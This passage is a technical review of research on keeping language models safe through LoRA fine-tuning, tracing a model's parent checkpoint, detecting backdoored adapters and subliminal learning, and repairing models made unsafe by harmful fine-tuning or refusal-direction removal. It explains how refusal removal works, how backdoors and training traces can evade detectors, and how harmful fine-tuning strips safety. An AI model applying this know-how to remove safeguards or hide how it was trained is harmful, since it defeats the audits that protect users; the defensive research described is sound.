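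SaLoRA instead acts during training and needs no unaligned checkpoint. Li, Si and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. If $U$ contains those directions, the layer computes

$$Wx + (I - UU^{\top})\,BA\,x$$

so the LoRA update $BA$ cannot write anything along them, whatever it learns.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts which inputs the update can affect. The team records each layer's inputs on harmful prompts and looks for the null space, the directions in which those inputs have no component. A matrix $P$ projects onto the null space, changing the update from $BA$ to $BAP$. For a recorded harmful input $x$, $Px = 0$, so fine-tuning cannot change the layer's output for $x$. How well this protects against new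 harmful prompts depends on how similar their layer inputs are to the recorded ones.

Developers can also use the same mathematics to protect a model's general capabilities during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that leaves the model's responses to general-capability inputs unchanged.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs |
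|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | After fine-tuning | Aligned and unaligned checkpoints, separable update |
| CSULoRA | After fine-tuning | Aligned and unaligned checkpoints, trained LoRA update |
| SaLoRA | During fine-tuning | Aligned model, about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers, task data |
| GuardSpace | During fine-tuning | Aligned model, a few hundred harmful prompts, task data |

The company can try the first two on the model it has. The other two would require the contractor to repeat the fine-tuning.

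### Results after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always damage safety, so the first check is how the model behaves after ordinary LoRA. Li, Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 23.7% with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with SafeLoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. The test prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that also supplied the prompts for SaLoRA's safety directions. This probably helped SaLoRA.

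Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and found that attacks succeeded 87% of the time after ordinary LoRA and 7% after SafeLoRA. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) instead of one and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Li, Si and colleagues used a classifier to judge harm. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the model and dataset match.

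More recently, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 Alpaca examples for their survey of fine-tuning security. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 82% to 95% with ordinary LoRA and to 99% with SaLoRA. Qwen3-4B refused 100% of the requests before fine-tuning and 99% after either method. With 100 test requests, the evidence for a benefit from SaLoRA is weak.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of harmful responses was 8.8% with LoRA, 8.8% with SafeLoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace. LoRA and SafeLoRA also had the same accuracy, 24.6%, so SafeLoRA's threshold probably left every update unchanged.

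### Results with harmful examples in the data

Safety is much harder to preserve when the training data includes even a few harmful examples. When Li and colleagues replaced 5% of the training data with harmful requests and answers, attacks succeeded 84% of the time against Llama trained with SaLoRA and 88% of the time against Qwen, compared with 96% and 94% with ordinary LoRA. The models learned to comply with harmful requests even though SaLoRA kept the update away from the chosen directions.

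GuardSpace did much better than SafeLoRA in its developers' tests. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 40.8% of Llama-2's responses were harmful after ordinary LoRA, 22.8% after SafeLoRA and 1.2% after GuardSpace. At 20%, the figures were 60.0%, 40.8% and 2.4%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed close to that of ordinary LoRA. In a separate test with 10% harmful data, removing the null-space projection raised harmful responses from 3.6% to 52.0%, so the projection clearly accounted for most of the protection. A projection built from only 120 harmful prompts left 24.8% of responses harmful, compared with 4–6% for projections built from more than about 220.

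Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also compared several methods on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful and the rest taught models to follow precise instructions about the form of an answer. One of the methods was SPLoRA, from *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), which measures how far each layer's update lies from its projection and removes the updates that look most harmful.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions followed | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: instructions followed |
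|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

SafeLoRA nearly solved the problem in Gemma but did not improve Llama's safety. The threshold was 0.5 for both models, and another setting might have worked better for Llama.

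CSULoRA's results are much better, although on Llama it lost about 40% of the improvement in instruction following. The results are preliminary because the team trained each model with one random seed and detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. The team also did not measure how often the corrected models refuse harmless requests, so some of the safety gain could come from models that refuse too much.

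### Comparing models that are equally good at the task

A safety method can also look effective because it stops the model from learning. Discarding the fine-tuning, for example, restores the original safety but leaves the model with nothing learned. RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights, came close to this in tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues. It cut Llama's attack success to 5.2%, but the model then followed instructions worse than before fine-tuning.

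Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose a capability goal first and then compare safety among models that reach it. Otherwise the result depends on arbitrary settings. For instance, the original SafeLoRA and SaLoRA experiments used different layers, LoRA ranks, learning rates, harmful questions and judges.

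The team fine-tuned four models on four harmless tasks with answers that a program can check, and tried four LoRA settings over five epochs. For ordinary LoRA they picked the most accurate checkpoint. For SafeLoRA they picked both the most accurate and the safest. A selection of the results shows how much this choice matters:

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy / harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
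|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, advanced science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Llama-1B, yes/no questions | 87.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 17.1% | 85.3% / 12.8% |
| Qwen-4B, mathematics | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-4B, school science | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |
| Qwen-8B, advanced science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

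Llama-8B scored 45.9% on mathematics before fine-tuning, so the safest SafeLoRA version had lost most of the accuracy gained from ordinary LoRA. The most accurate version kept nearly all of that gain and produced less than half as many harmful responses as ordinary LoRA. On advanced science, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-8B were less accurate and less safe than the ordinary LoRA versions.

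When the most accurate checkpoints are compared, SafeLoRA's rate of harmful responses is at least one percentage point lower in ten of the 16 combinations of model and task, at least one point higher in four, and about the same in two. SafeLoRA often helps, but a company cannot rely on it. Even in this comparison, capability is only roughly equal, because the checkpoints sometimes differ in accuracy by several points.

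The largest improvement in the table, from 48.7% to 5.8%, is probably the least meaningful. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the responses, labelled many of these answers harmful. SafeLoRA made the answers more coherent, so much of the fall may reflect fewer meaningless answers rather than fewer dangerous ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety for this reason.

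Their criticism applies less to some of SafeLoRA's original results. Hsu and colleagues found that on the dialogue task, with 100 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, SafeLoRA cut Llama-2's attack success from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only harmless data, so their findings do not overturn this result.

### Is there a distinct safety subspace?

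SafeLoRA and CSULoRA both assume the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model points towards safety. But that difference also includes everything else the aligned model learned, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment difference. These directions retained about the same share of both updates, whereas directions specific to safety should have favoured the useful one. Keeping them also made the mathematics update more useful, and the harmful update more harmful, than keeping random directions that retained as much of the update.

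The team then fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the weight update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. In a third experiment, they compared the main directions of the updates and found that the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment difference. The results were similar with models trained specifically for safety, including one trained with DPO, in place of the general chat models.

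These experiments are strong evidence against the usual justification for SafeLoRA. They suggest that the alignment difference contains directions in which weight changes have large effects, whether or not those effects relate to safety. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work and concede that their subspace is only a proxy and may include learning unrelated to safety. They present CSULoRA as a practical correction with no guarantee.

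Other researchers have argued that safety does have its own subspace. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that low-rank safety updates lie almost at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. It also finds that the number of directions in the update equals its LoRA rank, but that is the maximum for any LoRA update, so this reveals little about safety. Being almost at right angles to the original weights also doesn't show that later training on other tasks will avoid the same directions.

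*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) looks for directions in which small weight changes strongly affect the loss, then checks whether removing them changes how often the model refuses. This check links the directions to behaviour but does not show that they affect only safety. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test on Llama, attacks succeeded 71.5% of the time with this method, more often than with ordinary LoRA.

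A third proposal uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that these features can identify the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while some error always remains when the subspace is estimated directly. If this is right, a safety subspace could exist even though simpler methods fail to find it.

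Ponkshe and colleagues also go further than their evidence in concluding that safety is not linearly separable in activations. They found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems produce activations with overlapping main directions. But two groups of points can spread out in the same directions and still have different averages, which is enough for a probe to tell them apart. Arditi and colleagues' experiments on refusal show that a single direction can have a large effect on behaviour, and a comparison of dozens or hundreds of dominant directions could easily miss such a direction.

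GuardSpace's success is compatible with this, because the method requires harmful prompts to leave enough input directions free for the model to learn a new task. This is a weaker requirement than having a part of the weights that handles only safety, and GuardSpace's results support it for the tasks tested.

CSULoRA may likewise work without a distinct safety subspace, because shrinking any update brings the model closer to its aligned parent. The company can easily test this by multiplying the contractor's whole update by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then measuring how well each version answers customer questions and how often attacks succeed. If the model with the projected update is no safer than a scaled-down version that answers equally well, the choice of subspace did not help.

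## Finding out how a model was trained

To scale down or project the contractor's update, the company needs the checkpoint the contractor started from. If the contractor cannot or will not name it, the easiest first step is to read whatever records exist. The company can then test whether a suspected parent model is the parent, and compare the two models to infer what the fine-tuning changed.

### What the records contain

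Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers name any existing model they built on, the main public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. They also disclose whether they trained on user data or on text that other AI models generated.

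The summary leaves out individual documents, the training objectives and the order of the stages. Abliteration would not appear in it, because that edit uses no training data. Providers describe their training methods in separate technical documentation, which they give to regulators on request but don't have to publish. Most models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirement.

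The contractor probably has no duty to publish anything. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The company should therefore require training records in the contract, including the exact starting checkpoint, the data, the objectives and the order of the stages.

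### Testing a suspected parent

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only the models' outputs. They send both models the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and compare the next token. For $T$ prompts, the similarity between the suspected parent $f$ and the model under investigation $g$ is

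$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

which is simply the share of prompts on which they agree. Unrelated models also agree on many tokens, so the test needs a baseline. The researchers compute the same share $\mu_i$ for several control models that are known not to be the parent. For each control, the null hypothesis is $\mu \le \mu_i$, meaning that the suspected parent is no more similar to $g$ than the control is. The test declares parentage only if it can reject this hypothesis for every control, with at most a 5% chance of any false rejection.

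Suppose the contractor's model agrees with the suspected parent on 52% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.52 - 0.45}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.485 \times 0.515 / 1000}} \approx 3.1$$

where 0.485 is the average of the two shares. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand tries, so the suspected parent passes. With 47% instead of 52%, $z$ would be only 0.9 and the test would be inconclusive.

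Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of declared parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child pairs that the test found.

| Prompts | Models of 1–4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Models under 1 billion parameters: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
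| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

Using more prompts lowers precision because the test starts to detect slight similarities between models that are not parent and child. The 5% error rate applies to the claim that two models are unusually similar, and unusual similarity can have other causes, such as shared training data. Precision also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller and more varied ones. But when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as the company often could, precision was close to 100%.

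The researchers did not test the method against people who disguise a model's origin. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models with several sources, and the extended method returns a set of likely sources with a controlled error rate.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart by their outputs. The contractor might have started from an official chat model or from an abliterated copy of it, and the outputs of both would match those of the contractor's model almost equally often. Since the company has the weights of the contractor's model, it can subtract the official model's weights from them. If the contractor merged a rank-16 LoRA file into the official model, each difference has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding, and any matrix the LoRA did not change is identical. Abliteration changes each matrix $W$ it edits by $-rr^{\top}W$,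 so starting from the abliterated copy would add a difference along the same refusal direction $r$ to every edited matrix.

### Inferring the fine-tuning data

Once the company has the parent, it can look for traces of what the contractor taught the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

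$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and averaging over them removes most of what is specific to any one text. This leaves a constant shift that the fine-tuned model applies to nearly all text.

To interpret this shift, the team inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the token that best matches it. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the shift added, its reply urged the user to triple their risk.

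To measure how much these clues revealed, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the fine-tuning without seeing the data. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject. The tests covered 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as to treat false claims about baking as true or to hide a secret word.

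| What the agent could use | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clues only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation clues and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The clues clearly helped, but mostly with the broad subject. The set of models was also favourable, because 20 of the 33 had been trained on synthetic documents, which are generated texts that describe a fact or behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found such models easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

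Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always making baking-related text slightly more likely. Two results support this explanation. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even with only one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

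This limits the method's use outside the laboratory. Many developers mix in general data to preserve a model's abilities, and someone could do the same to hide how a model was trained, although one small Llama model learned the intended false facts less well when general data was mixed in. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Fine-tuning on a realistic specialist domain left weaker but partly detectable traces, and the contractor's customer-service data probably belongs in this group.

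### Comparing answers instead of activations

The company can also compare the two models using only what they write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A language model described how each pair of answers differed. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarise each group. This worked about as well as a more elaborate method that analyses the answers with a sparse autoencoder.

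In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, although it was relevant to only 3.4% of the test prompts. The simpler method also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was female. This assumption never showed in the model's answers to the test prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it.

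This result suggests that the 39% for the prompting agent underestimates what outputs can reveal. It does not show that reading answers is as good as reading activations, because both methods compared use only outputs. The prompting agent chose at most 50 prompts of its own, while Kempf and colleagues analysed a thousand varied ones. The company can do both, and it should include prompts from its own customers, since rare behaviour may never appear in general conversations.

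### Screening adapters for backdoors

Comparing answers is least useful against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word or sentence. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for signs of backdoors in the weights of LoRA files and similar adapters. They assembled 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with backdoors, and trained a small neural network to classify them using their full-size weight updates. For Llama-2-7B, the network classified 98–100% of new adapters correctly, and 97% when trained on only 100 adapters.

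This accuracy depends on the training examples resembling the suspect adapter. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of trigger and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% (chance) and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations. Training on three kinds raised accuracy on the fourth to at least 90%. The classifier also needs retraining for any model whose weight matrices have different dimensions.

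Attackers can try to adjust an adapter's weights to evade the classifier. The team argues that this badly damages the adapter, but one attack evaded detection 65% of the time while the adapter's ordinary accuracy stayed at 97% and its backdoor still worked 79% of the time. The attacker in this test had trained a copy of the classifier, which is feasible because the adapters are public.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) detected backdoored adapters with 100% accuracy on three model families, using only 20 summary statistics per adapter. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that a weight-based detector had to be calibrated to the base model, while one based on the model's behaviour transferred without adjustment. An investigator screening weights therefore still needs to know the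 base model. These detectors also don't test for faults that need no trigger, such as the company's model answering harmful requests openly.

### Traits that the data does not show

Fine-tuning data can also pass on a trait that nobody could find by reading the data. This is called subliminal learning. The misaligned number sequences that Cloud and colleagues generated with GPT-4.1 are one example. In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then use the remaining answers to fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same base model, without showing it the instruction about cats.

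In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), a student model trained on 25,800 such sequences with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point matters, and a simplified version is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the base model's outputs on some prompt respond to small weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

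$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its $J$ is different. The argument covers only a single small step, so it can't be used to predict how much of the trait will transfer.

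Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared start matters, mostly using Pythia, a family of small open models. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, then calculated how much those students' preference had risen.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
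|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers is much stronger when the teacher and student share a parent model, but it can occur without one. A shared parent did not consistently help when students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

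Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to the learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank rose. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, though it needed far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with it too, so "artifact" is too strong. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

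The effect depends heavily on context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that called the model ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model named the wolf 98% of the time under that prompt, but only 1% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. A company should therefore test a model with the system prompt used in its training, if it can find out what that was. It should also read the model's answers to everyday requests, because Feng and colleagues found student models that did not name the animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in stories.

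Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, and nobody knows how often subliminal learning causes serious faults in practice. But the work shows that the parent checkpoint can reveal more than the training data. When Minder and colleagues compared a cat-loving student with its parent, their agent identified the preference without asking either model any questions, though they had only one such model to test.

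### When there is no parent checkpoint

The model's immediate parent may be unavailable, either because the contractor started from a private model or because the original developer withdrew the checkpoint. An older ancestor can sometimes be used instead. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the base model from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as when it had the immediate parent. An unrelated model won't work, because the same position in its list of activations generally represents something else.

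If the company has no ancestor of the model, it can't isolate the contractor's update, so it can't project the update, scale it down or look for the pattern that abliteration leaves. It can still compare the model's answers with another model's, but it won't know whether a difference comes from the contractor's fine-tuning or from the missing parent. A provenance test that finds no match doesn't prove that the contractor trained the model from scratch, since the true parent may not have been among the candidates.

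Even if the company has the right parent model, subtracting the parent's weights gives the total change but not the order of the training stages, and any fault the parent already had cancels out. The company then has to rely on the model's behaviour, which can sometimes indicate what kind of training made it unsafe.

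## Repairing an unsafe model when the cause is known

Suppose the company now knows how its model became unsafe. The contractor may have trained it to imitate harmful answers or rewarded it for giving them, or somebody may have removed its refusal direction. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) say in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that repair after fine-tuning is hard partly because a provider may not know which examples did the damage or how the model changed. If they are right, a company that knows this should be able to choose a better repair. Kabir and Tiganj provide the most direct evidence, because they made two models unsafe in each of these three ways and tried the same remedies on every resulting model.

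### Equally harmful, unequally damaged

The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuse harmful requests. Harmful supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to imitate wording they were given, whereas harmful reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reinforced their own responses, so they could keep their usual way of writing. Removing the refusal direction changed only selected weight matrices.

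GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). All six unsafe models scored between about 4.6 and 5 on two collections of harmful requests, while the original Qwen model scored 1.04 and 1.60. Their other abilities differed enormously:

| Version | Qwen: mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen: programming | Llama: mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
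| RLVR | 69.4% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 68.9% |
| Direction removed | 69.4% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 66.5% |
| SFT | 9.1% | 34.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

RLVR had side effects in Llama. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, and its score on a test of social bias fell from 64.1% to 49.1%. Removing the direction lowered both scores less.

The effects of harmful RLVR also spread well beyond the training topic. In a separate experiment, eight harmful prompts from a single category, such as deception, were generally enough to make a model comply across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. A company that finds harmful answers on one subject should therefore test the others before judging how large the fault is.

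### What the models could still recognise

Kabir and Tiganj next checked whether the unsafe models could still recognise harmful requests. They told each model not to answer the request but to judge how clearly it violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. They took each judgement from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer labels, so a badly formatted reply could not distort the result.

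The RLVR models judged the requests much like the original models did, but complied with them when asked directly. The SFT models' judgements became much worse. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's judgements close to the original's and made Qwen's somewhat worse.

This self-audit has two weaknesses. It used only harmful requests, so a model that called every request a violation would get a perfect result. A company should include harmless requests too. The SFT models may also have failed because they could no longer handle this kind of question. Qwen's score on a test of following precise instructions had fallen from 68.9% to 24.9%.

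The second remedy was a safety-reflection prompt with instructions for the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then give only its final answer.

| Version | Qwen: harmfulness without → with reflection | Llama: harmfulness without → with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 4.99 → 1.53 | 4.98 → 2.56 |
| SFT | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.83 → 4.78 |

For Qwen after RLVR, the prompt reversed nearly 90% of the increase in harmfulness. Removing the refusal direction gave intermediate results, with a moderate improvement in Qwen and a larger one in Llama.

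If the company's model responds like Qwen after RLVR, the company can add the reflection prompt to the system prompt the same day. This is an emergency measure, because the test used plain harmful requests that didn't try to talk the model out of its reflection, and Llama's 2.56 is still too high for customer service.

### Restoring the refusal direction

The third remedy worked on the activations. Let $v$ be the refusal direction of the original model, scaled to length 1. For each prompt, Kabir and Tiganj ran both the original and the unsafe model and measured how far the activations of each lay along $v$:

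$$\alpha_{\text{original}} = v^{\top} h_{\text{original}}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{unsafe}} = v^{\top} h_{\text{unsafe}}$$

They then moved the unsafe model's activations towards the original's, along this direction only:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{unsafe}} + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{unsafe}})\,v$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the patched activations have the original score along $v$, and a larger $\lambda$ overshoots it. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every prompt, this patch adds only what is missing, so it changes nothing on a harmless prompt where the two models' scores already match.

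They also measured how much of the original contrast between harmful and harmless prompts each unsafe model retained along $v$:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{v^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}) \text{ in the unsafe model}}{v^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}) \text{ in the original}}$$

An invented example shows how the same patch can succeed or fail. Suppose a model has two activations and $v = (1, 0)$, so the first activation is the refusal score. The second represents everything that favours compliance. Later layers subtract the second from the first, and the model refuses if the result is positive. On harmless prompts, the first activation is zero in every version of the model.

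| Version | Activations on a harmful prompt | Result in later layers | After resetting the first number to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | 3, refuses | no change |
| Direction removed | (0, 1) | −1, complies | 3, refuses |
| RLVR | (3, 5) | −2, complies | −1, still complies |
| SFT | (1, 5), and later layers count only a tenth of the first number | −4.9, complies | −4.6, still complies |

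If only the direction is missing, putting it back restores the refusal. The hypothetical RLVR model retains three quarters of its refusal score, but something else now outweighs it. A patch with $\lambda = 3$ would raise the refusal score to 6 and produce a refusal. In the SFT model, the later layers now barely respond to the refusal score, so even a much stronger patch would achieve little.

The real models followed this pattern in both families. Models with the direction removed retained almost none of the contrast, and the patch repaired them well. RLVR models retained much more of the contrast than SFT models did, and the patch partly repaired them but had almost no effect on SFT models. Kabir and Tiganj tried many layers and strengths and reported the best result for each model, so a poor choice of layer or strength cannot explain the failure on SFT models.

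The patch is more useful as a test than as a permanent repair, because both the original model and the unsafe model have to process every prompt. If the model has only lost its refusal direction and the company has the original weights, a better solution is to compute the part that the edit removed from each matrix, $rr^{\top}W$, and add it back. This restores the original matrix exactly if nobody has changed it since the edit. If the contractor fine-tuned the model after the edit, the addition leaves the contractor's update in place, but the company would have to test whether refusals return.

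### Writing the direction into the weights

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, developed a permanent version for models that lost some of their safety during harmless fine-tuning. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction $r$ from the parent model and changes a weight matrix of the fine-tuned model as follows:

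$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

$\Pi$ projects onto the directions in which the layer's output is strongest on harmful prompts. If the layer used to output $h$, it now outputs

$$h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

so the edit amplifies whatever the layer already writes along the parent's refusal direction, mostly on harmful prompts. It takes no training and no second model at run time.

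Knowing the parent improved the repair here, because the parent's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In tests on a medical version of Llama-2, an automated attack that uses the model's weights succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% with the model's own direction and 4% with the parent's. These figures come from a simpler version of the edit without $\Pi$. Chhabra and colleagues found that the parent's direction distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more sharply at the last token of the prompt.

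The model closest to the company's was a financial version of Gemma 2, which answered 21% of plain harmful requests. SPECTRA reduced that to 0% and cut harmful answers to financial questions from 71.8% to 7.0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. A financial version of Llama-2 improved much less. Its results did not change in three of the five general tests, although it already gave no harmful answers in one of those. The team tuned the settings separately for each model, so a company should expect to do the same.

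SPECTRA cannot repair a layer if somebody has removed the same direction from it. The layer then writes nothing along $r$, so $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is zero and amplifying it has no effect. The company would have to add the missing component back instead. A company that knows the cause can therefore choose between these two repairs before trying either.

### A diagnostic sequence

The company can use the same measurements to narrow down an unknown cause. The first two measurements require only the model, and the last two also require the original model.

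| Test | After direction removal | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-audit questions | Near the original (Llama) or somewhat worse (Qwen) | Near the original | Collapse |
| 2. Reflection prompt | Moderate (Qwen) or larger (Llama) improvement | Large improvement | Almost no improvement |
| 3. Retained refusal contrast | Almost none | Much of it | Less than after RLVR |
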